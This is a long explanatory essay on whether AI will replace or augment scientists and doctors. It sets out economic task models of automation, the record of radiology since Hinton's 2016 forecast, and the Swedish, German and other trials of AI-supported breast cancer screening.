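# Will AI replace scientists and doctors, or change their work?

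## What it means to replace or to augment an expert

AI systems can now do much of what doctors and scientists spend years learning to do. They diagnose difficult test cases more accurately than generalist doctors, propose hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, and have proved theorems that mathematicians could not. Economists, doctors and scientists disagree about whether hospitals, universities and companies will therefore stop needing these experts or will need them for different work.

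An expert's job includes many kinds of work, so an AI may do one of them superbly and leave the rest unchanged. *Automation* means that a machine does a task a person used to do. *Augmentation* means that a machine makes a person more productive or more accurate at work the person still does. *Replacement* means that an employer or a patient no longer needs the professional at all. A hospital can automate many tasks without replacing anyone, and it can also augment its doctors so well that it hires fewer of them.

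### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from the task, one unit of work within a job, such as reading a scan or choosing an experiment. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production in terms of how tasks are divided between labour and capital, meaning machines and software. Displacement occurs when capital takes over tasks from workers. Innovation counteracts this by creating new tasks in which people have the advantage, an effect called "reinstatement". *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had a specialty that did not exist in 1940.

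The number of tasks a machine can do is a poor guide to pay or employment, because the effect depends heavily on which tasks it takes over. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and shelving. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The same pattern held across 303 occupations.

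Autor and Thompson's explanation is that expertise is a barrier to entry. A worker must be able to do every task left in the job, so automating the hard tasks lets more people qualify and lowers pay, while automating the easy ones leaves fewer people qualified and raises pay. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who once needed to know the streets. After satellite navigation, there were many more drivers, and they earned less. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because clerks became more productive, so fewer were needed to meet the demand for bookkeeping.

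Diagnosis is among the most expert things a doctor does. If AI took it over, the better-paid accounting clerk would be the wrong precedent, and medicine might end up with more people providing care, at lower pay, and fewer of them doctors. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a small example of this in the pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen at once. Before that, one person drew the blood, another analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result.

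The outcome also depends on whether a job's tasks stay together. They often do because they are awkward to split. For example, the doctor who examined a patient is usually best placed to explain the options. But employers can reorganize jobs. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, imagines a hospital where AI reads the images. The hospital might have one clinician handle consultations and oversee the AI, or it might assign the oversight to a separate specialist. The same technology would have quite different effects on the people who used to read the images, depending on which arrangement the hospital chose.

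### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments about AI and experts often slide between these claims:

- AI does a particular task better than the expert does.
- The expert working with AI does better than AI working alone.
- Employers will need fewer experts.

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would become better than them at reading images. That conclusion needs a further argument, since doctors also examine patients and persuade frightened ones to have operations, and an AI could outperform them at diagnosis without doing either. But employers may need fewer experts even where AI is somewhat worse, if it is cheap enough and the buyers of the service don't much mind.

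Researchers have begun to test, in trials of doctors working with AI, whether an expert improves on the AI's own answer. The expert adds accuracy only if she can tell which of the AI's outputs are wrong. She may accept a suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency called *automation bias*, or overrule the AI when it is right. If the AI is better than she is and she cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, her changes will on average make the result worse.

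Whether an expert with AI does better than the AI alone doesn't settle how many experts keep their jobs. Suppose she does better, and also works twice as fast as she used to. Unless patients or funders want twice as much work, some experts' jobs are at risk. If she adds nothing to the AI's accuracy, a hospital may still keep her because the law requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve the AI's output before it takes effect, or because somebody has to answer for mistakes. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) fear that science is heading for a version of this, in which machines do the intellectual work and researchers curate the results but remain responsible for them. They describe their account of the risks as intentionally exaggerated, but such a change would be possible without showing up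 in the number of researchers employed.

### The argument that AI makes experts more valuable

AI makes some tasks quick and cheap, but treating a patient or completing a piece of research still requires other tasks. These now take up most of the time and determine how many patients get treated and how much research gets finished. The slowest necessary step is the *bottleneck*, and it limits output however fast the other steps become. Once the other steps are quick and cheap, anything that increases the bottleneck's capacity is worth more than before.

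Economists call one input a *complement* of another if it becomes more valuable when the other gets cheaper or better. Autor (2015) argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that tasks that can't be automated are generally complements of those that can. So if expert work is the bottleneck, an hour of the expert's time becomes more valuable. A bottleneck can matter even where AI only makes people faster and takes over none of their tasks. In a model from *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), total productivity depends especially on the tasks that have few workers.

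*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. It builds on an older model in which one weak link lowers the value of the whole effort, as when a failed seal, the O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a treatment works only when both the diagnosis and the treatment plan are right, and a doctor gets each right 80% of the time, the probabilities multiply and 64% of patients do well. If AI raises the accuracy of the diagnosis to 95%, each extra percentage point of accuracy in the plan adds 0.95 of a point to the success rate, up from 0.8. The doctor also has more time to spend on the plan. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that indices which average the risk to each task overstate displacement when tasks are complements. This result comes from a model, and how closely medicine or science resembles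 that model is an open question.

Acemoglu and colleagues add that a machine working unsupervised has to be nearly flawless when the stakes are high, whereas one that assists an expert can be useful even if it is much less reliable. A doctor diagnoses better with a stethoscope than without one, even though it doesn't detect every problem. On this view, the errors of current AI are a reason to expect collaboration, but that reason weakens as the error rate falls.

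One condition is that the bottleneck must be expert labour, which it may not be. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the bottleneck in science to move to physical testing as the cost of generating a hypothesis approaches zero. Testing depends partly on skilled human work, but also on laboratory equipment, scarce materials and volunteers for clinical trials. A shortage of volunteers, for example, would not benefit a scientist whose strength was having ideas.

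### The argument that the remaining tasks run out

All of this requires tasks that AI cannot do, or cannot do cheaply, and the set of such tasks is shrinking. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) traces this change in social science. Software took over statistical calculation from the 1970s, gathering data from the web in the 2000s, and text analysis in the 2010s. Each time, researchers kept the interpretation or theory. Since about 2024, AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) have been taking over the reasoning as well. Zhang lists what remains human in this latest wave as an "open question".

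Zhang thinks that AI agents struggle with original theory and with the unwritten knowledge people acquire by working in a field. On this account, every stage of research includes some work that AI can do and some that still needs a scientist, so scientists cannot just design the study and leave the rest to AI. But Zhang was writing in March 2026, and lists of what AI cannot do have tended to become outdated quickly.

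In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo takes the argument to its limit. He supposes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He uses "bottleneck" more broadly, for any work without which the economy cannot keep growing, such as scientific research. This work must expand along with everything else, but the supply of human workers cannot expand that fast, so AI ends up doing all of it, alone or alongside people. In this model, wages do not fall to zero, and on average they end up higher than before. But a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replicate her work, and labour's share of total income tends to zero. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) reaches a similar result with a standard task model, in which labour's share falls as automation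 advances and collapses when automation is complete.

One objection to replacing experts with AI, especially in medicine, is that people want a human being. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. It seems they would not if the illness were dangerous and puzzling, but this argument is less convincing when patients come largely for another person's company.

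Restrepo assumes, rather than shows, that AI can do every task. So the two sides disagree less about the economics than about how far and how soon the set of human tasks will shrink. AI also may not need to be better than the expert at every step, which favours the pessimists. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence in which AI can run several consecutive steps as a chain. It finds that work no longer always goes to whoever is relatively better at it, because handing a case back to a person for one step in the middle can lose more than the person would add.

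The other consideration is *deskilling*, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. Salatino and colleagues worry that young researchers may never learn to spot technical errors if AI agents do all the groundwork people used to learn from. If catching the AI's mistakes is the expert task that remains, and people learn it by doing the tasks that AI has taken over, the supply of people who can do it will run out within a generation of trainees.

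### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on demand. Suppose an expert takes 60 minutes per case and spends 40% of that time on one task. If AI halves the time for that task from 24 minutes to 12, each case takes 48 minutes and her output per hour rises by 25%. But she also has to check the AI's work. If checking takes up a quarter of the time saved, each case takes 51 minutes and her output per hour rises by only 18%.

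Whether her employer then needs fewer experts depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by one per cent. This reasoning follows Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. Each case now needs 0.8 times as much labour, and if prices follow costs, the price of a case also falls to 0.8 times its old level. The number of cases people want is then multiplied by 0.8 to the power −*e*, and employment by 0.8 to the power (1 − *e*).

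| Change in the expert's work | Hours per case | Employment at *e* = 0.5 | At *e* = 1 | At *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI halves the task | 0.80 | −11% | no change | +12% |
| The same, with checking | 0.85 | −8% | no change | +8% |
| AI does the whole task | 0.60 | −23% | no change | +29% |
| AI does 90% of the job | 0.10 | −68% | no change | +216% |

Better AI makes the effect on employment larger, but whether employment rises or falls depends only on demand. The middle column applies to a research funder with a fixed budget. The funder buys 25% more studies for the same money and pays for the same number of scientists.

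The American textile industry has fit both outer columns at different times. In the nineteenth century, Bessen reports, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Later, most people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales only a little. American producers of woven cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though trade accounts for some of that loss. Elasticity tends to fall as a product gets cheaper, so a single value of *e* is unreliable for very large savings. Bessen gives no estimate for medical care or research.

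The formula also assumes that the AI costs nothing, the expert's wage stays the same, and her time is the only cost of a case. It assumes that more experts will be available if there are more cases, although a doctor takes about a decade to train. It assumes that prices follow costs, but in medicine governments and insurers set many fees, and patients seldom pay the full amount themselves. Finally, it assumes that quality stays the same, although a more accurate service might attract more patients even if the price didn't change.

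The most important assumption is that some of the work stays with the expert. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10%. Gans replies that they may instead have less work, with fewer people needed to do it. The table's last row allows for both outcomes. With *e* at 1.5, the number of experts more than triples, and under the formula it grows without limit as the hours per case approach zero. The formula fails at zero, because the price of a case then depends on the cost of computing rather than on anyone's wage. A hospital that needs none of a doctor's time to treat a patient employs no doctors, however many patients come.

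## Radiology after the 2016 forecast that it would disappear

Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and other medical images. Their specialty offers a long test of the claim that AI will replace experts, because in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists and predicted when AI would outperform them. At a conference in Toronto, he called it obvious that deep learning, in which software learns from large numbers of examples, would do better than radiologists within five years. Data Skeptic quotes him adding that "it might be ten years". According to DOTmed, his reason was that the software would be able to get "a lot more experience".

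Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. He now distinguishes Hinton's forecast that AI would take over the task of diagnosis from the advice to stop training radiologists. The forecast was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on much outside it, such as how hospitals work.

Radiology looked like the easiest specialty to automate because the images are digital, much of the work is recognizing patterns, and developers can score a model's answers against known diagnoses. In the Works in Progress essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the researcher Deena Mousa gives the example of CheXNet, a free model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists.

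Hinton has revised his view several times. He told the New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). In an interview two months later, he said he had been off by "about a factor of three", though he did not mean the number exactly, and partly blamed medicine's conservatism (Digital Watch, 2025, *Are we creating alien beings?*).

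By June 2026, Hinton was calling his 2016 forecast a "bad prediction". In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he says he overlooked that cheaper reading would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of radiology on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a job where he only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists helping on a few tricky ones. He doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

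### The American record

The number of radiologists in the United States has grown modestly. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports 34,328 in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12%. This was only slightly faster than population growth, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology reports growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The Mayo Clinic, often cited in this debate, has expanded its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, but it is far from a typical hospital.

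Pay has risen faster. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to a survey by the medical website Medscape cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. That average is based on only about 177 radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* gives a much lower mean wage of $359,820 in May 2024, which still made radiologists the fifth-best-paid group of doctors on its list.

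Employers are struggling to hire. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey* reports that 67% of surveyed radiologists said their practices were understaffed.

Hospitals offered a record 1,208 residency places (training posts for new specialists) in diagnostic radiology in 2025. In 2026 they offered 1,239 and filled 98% of them, according to match results published by AuntMinnie (2026). But APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, reports that the number of applicants has fallen 15.5% since 2023, to about 2,000. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez she worries that hype about AI could put students off. The decline is consistent with her worry, but the figures don't show whether AI hype caused it.

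The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects employment to grow, with 3% more radiologist jobs in 2034 than in 2024, the same growth as for all occupations. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* forecasts 47,119 radiologists in 2055, up from 37,482 in 2023, even if the number of training places stays flat. But that study forecasts only supply, based on how many people will enter and leave the profession, and hospitals might not want to hire them all.

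The number of AI products has grown much faster than the number of radiologists. In 2016 the American market had 25 AI products for radiology, according to Issue Number One. By December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorized 1,357 AI devices. Of these, 1,041 were for radiology, according to the CNN report *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). IntuitionLabs cites a count of 1,104 radiology devices at the end of 2025.

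### Narrow tools and unfamiliar hospitals

One explanation for the growth in jobs is that each product does very little. A typical model detects one finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest CT. A radiologist would need dozens of models to cover a day's work, and would get separate answers instead of a description of the scan. Works in Progress reports that about 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of American imaging. Models can also lack context that any doctor would have. One radiologist described a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks in the image.

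The narrowness of AI tools in radiology explains a lot about the past decade, but it may not last through the next one. The tools are narrow because developers trained each one on a large set of labelled examples of one condition. A general-purpose model that accepts any image would remove this limit if it read scans reliably enough.

Accuracy also falls when a tool moves to a new hospital, which may have different scanners or keep records differently. Works in Progress puts the drop at up to 20 percentage points. Developers often fail to check for it. Among the models in 2024 whose developers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

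But 20 points is the bad end of the range, and developers can reduce the problem by using data from more places. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports on an international study of a model for detecting prostate cancer. On data from outside the set used to build it (external validation), the model had an AUC of 89%. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so guessing would give 50%.

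Even a model that does well on stored images from many hospitals may not help patients much. The FDA approved an early kind of detection software for mammograms in 1998, after it did well in trials. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying radiologists $7 extra per scan to use it, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of mammograms. Yet in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payments in 2018.

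Today's models are much better than that software, and some have helped in ordinary practice. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes an algorithm that helped radiologists detect more brain aneurysms. But few products have had to pass a demanding test. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, only about three of the cleared radiology tools (0.3%) have a registered trial that follows patients forward in time.

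### How much of the job is reading

The most popular explanation is that radiologists do far more than read scans. They also decide how to scan patients, advise other doctors, teach, and in some cases perform procedures. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

This figure is less reliable than its popularity suggests. A reader of the essay pointed out that the other 64% included teaching, procedures and meals, while talking to colleagues took up only 17.8%. Many radiologists don't teach or do procedures. Jeff Chang, who later co-founded Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he spent a decade reading 150 to 200 studies per night shift, which is close to the job Hinton had in mind.

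If AI did all the reading, which is 36% of the work, and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, employment would fall by 20% under the formula in the previous section. For a group of radiologists who spend 70% of their time reading, it would fall by 45%. So radiologists' other tasks limit how many jobs AI could eliminate, but they can't explain why the number of jobs went up.

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects doctors to use the time AI saves them for their other tasks, much as Amodei expects of workers in general. The same objection applies, because a hospital without a backlog of consultations could hire fewer radiologists instead.

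### Signatures and liability

Some of the obstacles would remain even if AI read every scan perfectly. Medicare and Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, pay for an imaging study only if a licensed physician makes the final read. The FDA also requires more of autonomous tools than of assistive ones. The maker of an assistive tool mostly has to show that the tool performs as well as products already on sale, while the maker of an autonomous tool must also show that it will reject any scan it can't read reliably, such as a blurry one.

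Insurers are also wary, because a faulty model could harm far more patients at once than a careless radiologist could. According to Works in Progress, diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Many policies therefore cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

These rules partly reflect the state of the technology, and strong evidence of safety would weaken the case for them. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, already works without a doctor reading the image. It is approved only for adults not previously diagnosed with such damage, and it must reject poor photographs. The manufacturer compensates clinics for the software's mistakes if the clinics followed the instructions. So regulators and insurers can accommodate an autonomous tool, at least for a single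 well-defined question. It is less clear whether they would accept one that reads scans of many kinds, and better models alone wouldn't settle that.

The Medicare rule that a physician must make the final read may also protect fewer jobs than people expect, because it doesn't fix how long the read takes. If AI became so reliable that a quick look was enough, a few radiologists could sign off on many scans. The physician might not be a radiologist, either. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told CNN he worries that hospitals will be tempted to use a primary care doctor instead of a specialist, which he thinks would be a mistake for most of the conditions radiologists handle.

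### Demand for scans

Radiology has had a big rise in productivity before, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Vancouver General Hospital found that within a year of the switch its radiologists were 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT. Yet Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. The switch cut the typical wait for an X-ray report from 76 hours to 38 for patients leaving emergency departments. With faster results, doctors found more reasons to order scans. Whole-body CT, for example, had been reserved for exceptional injuries but became common.

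This is the best evidence that demand for imaging is elastic. It isn't conclusive, because scanners were improving at the same time and doctors might have ordered more scans anyway.

The recent increase is harder to credit to AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Americans are getting older, and Issue Number One cites an estimate that people over 65 have scans at least twice as often as everyone else. Emergency doctors order scans when they lack time for a full examination, or to protect themselves against lawsuits. None of this depends on scans getting cheaper. It would have kept radiologists busy even without deep learning, so the rise in their pay and numbers doesn't show that AI increases the demand for experts. Salaries are also high because radiologists are scarce. They take years to train, and the share who leave the profession each year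 rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

The American College of Radiology expects demand for imaging to grow by 17% for MRI and 25% for CT by 2055. If AI let each radiologist handle twice as many scans, that growth would not come close to using up the extra capacity. Radiologists would then have enough work only if cheaper reading led to many more scans, as the switch to digital seems to have done. But reading is only part of the cost of a scan, because a hospital also needs the machine and somebody to operate it.

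### The working day with AI

At hospitals that use AI, it has changed how radiologists spend their time. Some programs sort the worklist so that urgent cases come first. Others check every scan for blood clots, even when the patient came in for something else, and others draft part of the report. Software also speeds up MRI scans and cleans up the images before a radiologist sees them. Francis Baffour, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, told Lohr that AI is "everywhere in our workflow now". Across the country, though, Issue Number One reports that about 30% of radiologists used AI routinely in 2025.

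Tools that take measurements or write text can save a lot of time because they take over a whole task. Theodora Potretzke, also at Mayo, used to measure kidneys largely by hand with an on-screen ruler. A program she helped design now does it instantly, saving her 15 to 30 minutes per kidney image. Rad AI's software writes the conclusions of reports, which the company says saves nearly an hour per shift.

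Radiologists who use AI tools to detect disease still have to read the scan, and they also have to deal with the tools' alerts. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such tools "can slow radiology down" because somebody must work out which detections are real. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an optimist about AI, says it gives him more decisions to make every day. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said the tools' accuracy met expectations.

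False alarms are common even with an accurate tool, because most patients don't have the disease it looks for. Suppose that 10 patients in 1,000 have a condition, and a tool catches 95% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. It will raise nine or ten correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so the radiologist must dismiss about five of every six alerts without dismissing the real one. Knowable Magazine describes how hard this is when the software gives no reasons and may have detected something she can't see. A later section covers the experiments on how well radiologists do this.

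The evidence on whether AI saves radiologists time is therefore mixed, and much of it is weak. Potretzke and Moriarity are describing their own work, and Rad AI is selling a product. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports on new "AI-native" practices that also claim to make radiologists more efficient. None of these sources timed the same work with and without AI, the kind of comparison Vancouver General made when it gave up film. A tool that saves no time can still be worth having, as the aneurysm algorithm may be, but it will not reduce the number of radiologists a hospital needs. The clearest reduction in reading comes from breast screening, where a Swedish trial used AI so that most women's mammograms needed only one reader.

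### Whether the forecast was early or wrong

Hinton's ten-year deadline passed in late 2026, with doctors still making the final read. He and others say he was early. If he was wrong by a factor of three, his five years become fifteen and end in 2031, about when doctors who started radiology training in 2026 will finish. His ten years become thirty and end in 2046, which would give those doctors about fifteen years of practice.

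The employment record doesn't refute this. For most of the decade, the typical radiologist either used no AI or used it to look for a few specific findings. Radiologists' continued employment shows that narrow assistants didn't make them redundant, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI that can read any scan by itself. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine, whose death could have many causes but whose survival shows that the air is safe. Since radiologists are thriving in a job that was so clearly at risk, he takes this as a reason for confidence about other jobs. His argument requires that radiologists have already been exposed to the threat, but most of it hasn't reached them yet.

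The reply that Hinton was early would be more convincing if it included a new date. In 2026 he said only that AI would read nearly all scans "in the end", which no evidence could contradict. The share of scans that insurers pay for without a doctor reading them would be a better test than the number of radiologists. That share is now close to zero in the United States, largely because of payment rules, so a rise could reflect a change in those rules as well as in the technology.

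Hinton's advice was a mistake even if his forecast comes true in 2031. Radiology training takes five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the last new radiologists would have qualified by about 2022. At the 2022 rate of departures, the country would have lost roughly a tenth of its radiologists by 2026, with no software ready to do their work.

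## Breast cancer screening with one reader instead of two

Breast screening programmes regularly invite healthy women for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Radiologists check every image for signs of cancer, and fewer than one in a hundred shows it. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. They often take difficult cases to a consensus meeting to decide whether to clear the woman or recall her for more tests.

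A second reader adds a little accuracy but takes a lot of radiologists' time. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, as they assume, finding each extra cancer takes about 45 hours of second reading.

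### How the Swedish trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could make most of those second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Only 0.2% of the first 80,000 women opted out, so the participants were close to the ordinary screening population. Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit in Malmö read the images, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

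In the AI group, the procedure was as follows:

1. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammogram if the score was 1 to 9. Two radiologists read it if the score was 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologist knew the score and first read the image without further help. If the score was 8 or more, she then looked again with the software's marks on suspicious areas.
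4. She cleared the woman, recalled her or asked for a consensus meeting. The instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false, but a radiologist made every final decision.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score, although doing so might seem to invite automation bias. They hoped it would make readers less likely to recall women with low scores, which would reduce false alarms, and more likely to recall women with high ones.

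### More cancers found with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the readings needed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up.

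| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

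With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. The false-positive rate, meaning recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer, was about 1.5% in both groups.

The main risk of dropping the second reader is that more cancers are missed. Some of these would appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues decided in advance that AI would pass if the data ruled out a rise of more than 20% in the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher), so AI passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) credits AI with the 12% reduction,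 but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The trial provides stronger evidence that removing nearly half the readings did not cause a large rise in interval cancers.

The reason detection improved is less clear. The readers had the scores and the marks together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The trial also had no AI-only group, so the table doesn't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

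### Images that no radiologist reads

Some of MASAI's figures suggest that the single radiologist contributed little on low-risk images. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group included 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists found six of the group's 244 detected cancers in these mammograms, or about one for every 5,000 readings. These readings made up about two-thirds of the work that remained after AI had removed most of the second readings.

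The German study PRAIM, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use software from the company Vara. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared an image that the software rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert prompting a second look. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled a similar share of women in both groups.

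PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI that AI improves detection, because the radiologists chose when to use it. Some read the mammograms tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers to find in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Vara also employs some of the researchers.

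But PRAIM does show what radiologists add when they read images that AI would have cleared. In the AI group, the software tagged about 155,000 mammograms as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven in the AI group as a whole. Radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on each mammogram tagged normal. At that speed, reading all of them twice takes about 170 hours per cancer found.

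Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged images. There would have been 57% fewer readings. The detection rate would still have been 17% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower. A programme would have to decide whether finding 20 cancers justifies that much reading and nearly 1,900 false alarms. Leaving the images unread would harm the women whose cancers AI missed.

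*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in a Norwegian study of stored images. Using AI to decide which scans needed a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70%, while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, Spain, tested such an arrangement on 31,301 women as they came for screening. AI cleared the low-risk mammograms by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the radiologists' workload fell by more than 60% and detection rose by over 15%, but recalls rose by around 14%. The same mammograms also went through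 standard double reading, according to the trial's abstract on the site of the French Institut national du cancer, so no woman had to rely on AI alone.

Britain is moving more cautiously. Its EDITH trial began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast*, lists two alternatives to double reading. In one, AI replaces the second reader, and in the other it sorts the images as in MASAI. The Xinhua journalist Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that at least one radiologist will still read every image.

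### One product, experienced readers and overdiagnosis

MASAI tested one version of one product on one type of mammography machine. Other products may do worse, but *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that several had almost the same accuracy on Norwegian mammograms, with an AUC between 92% and 93%. It also found that a newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the version in MASAI, but was no better at flagging interval cancers. These results come from stored images, and the mammogram software of the 1990s also did well in tests before it disappointed in clinics. EDITH, which uses products from four companies, should provide better evidence. It will also test a longer gap between screenings. British women wait three years, against two or less in Sweden,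 so a missed cancer has longer to grow.

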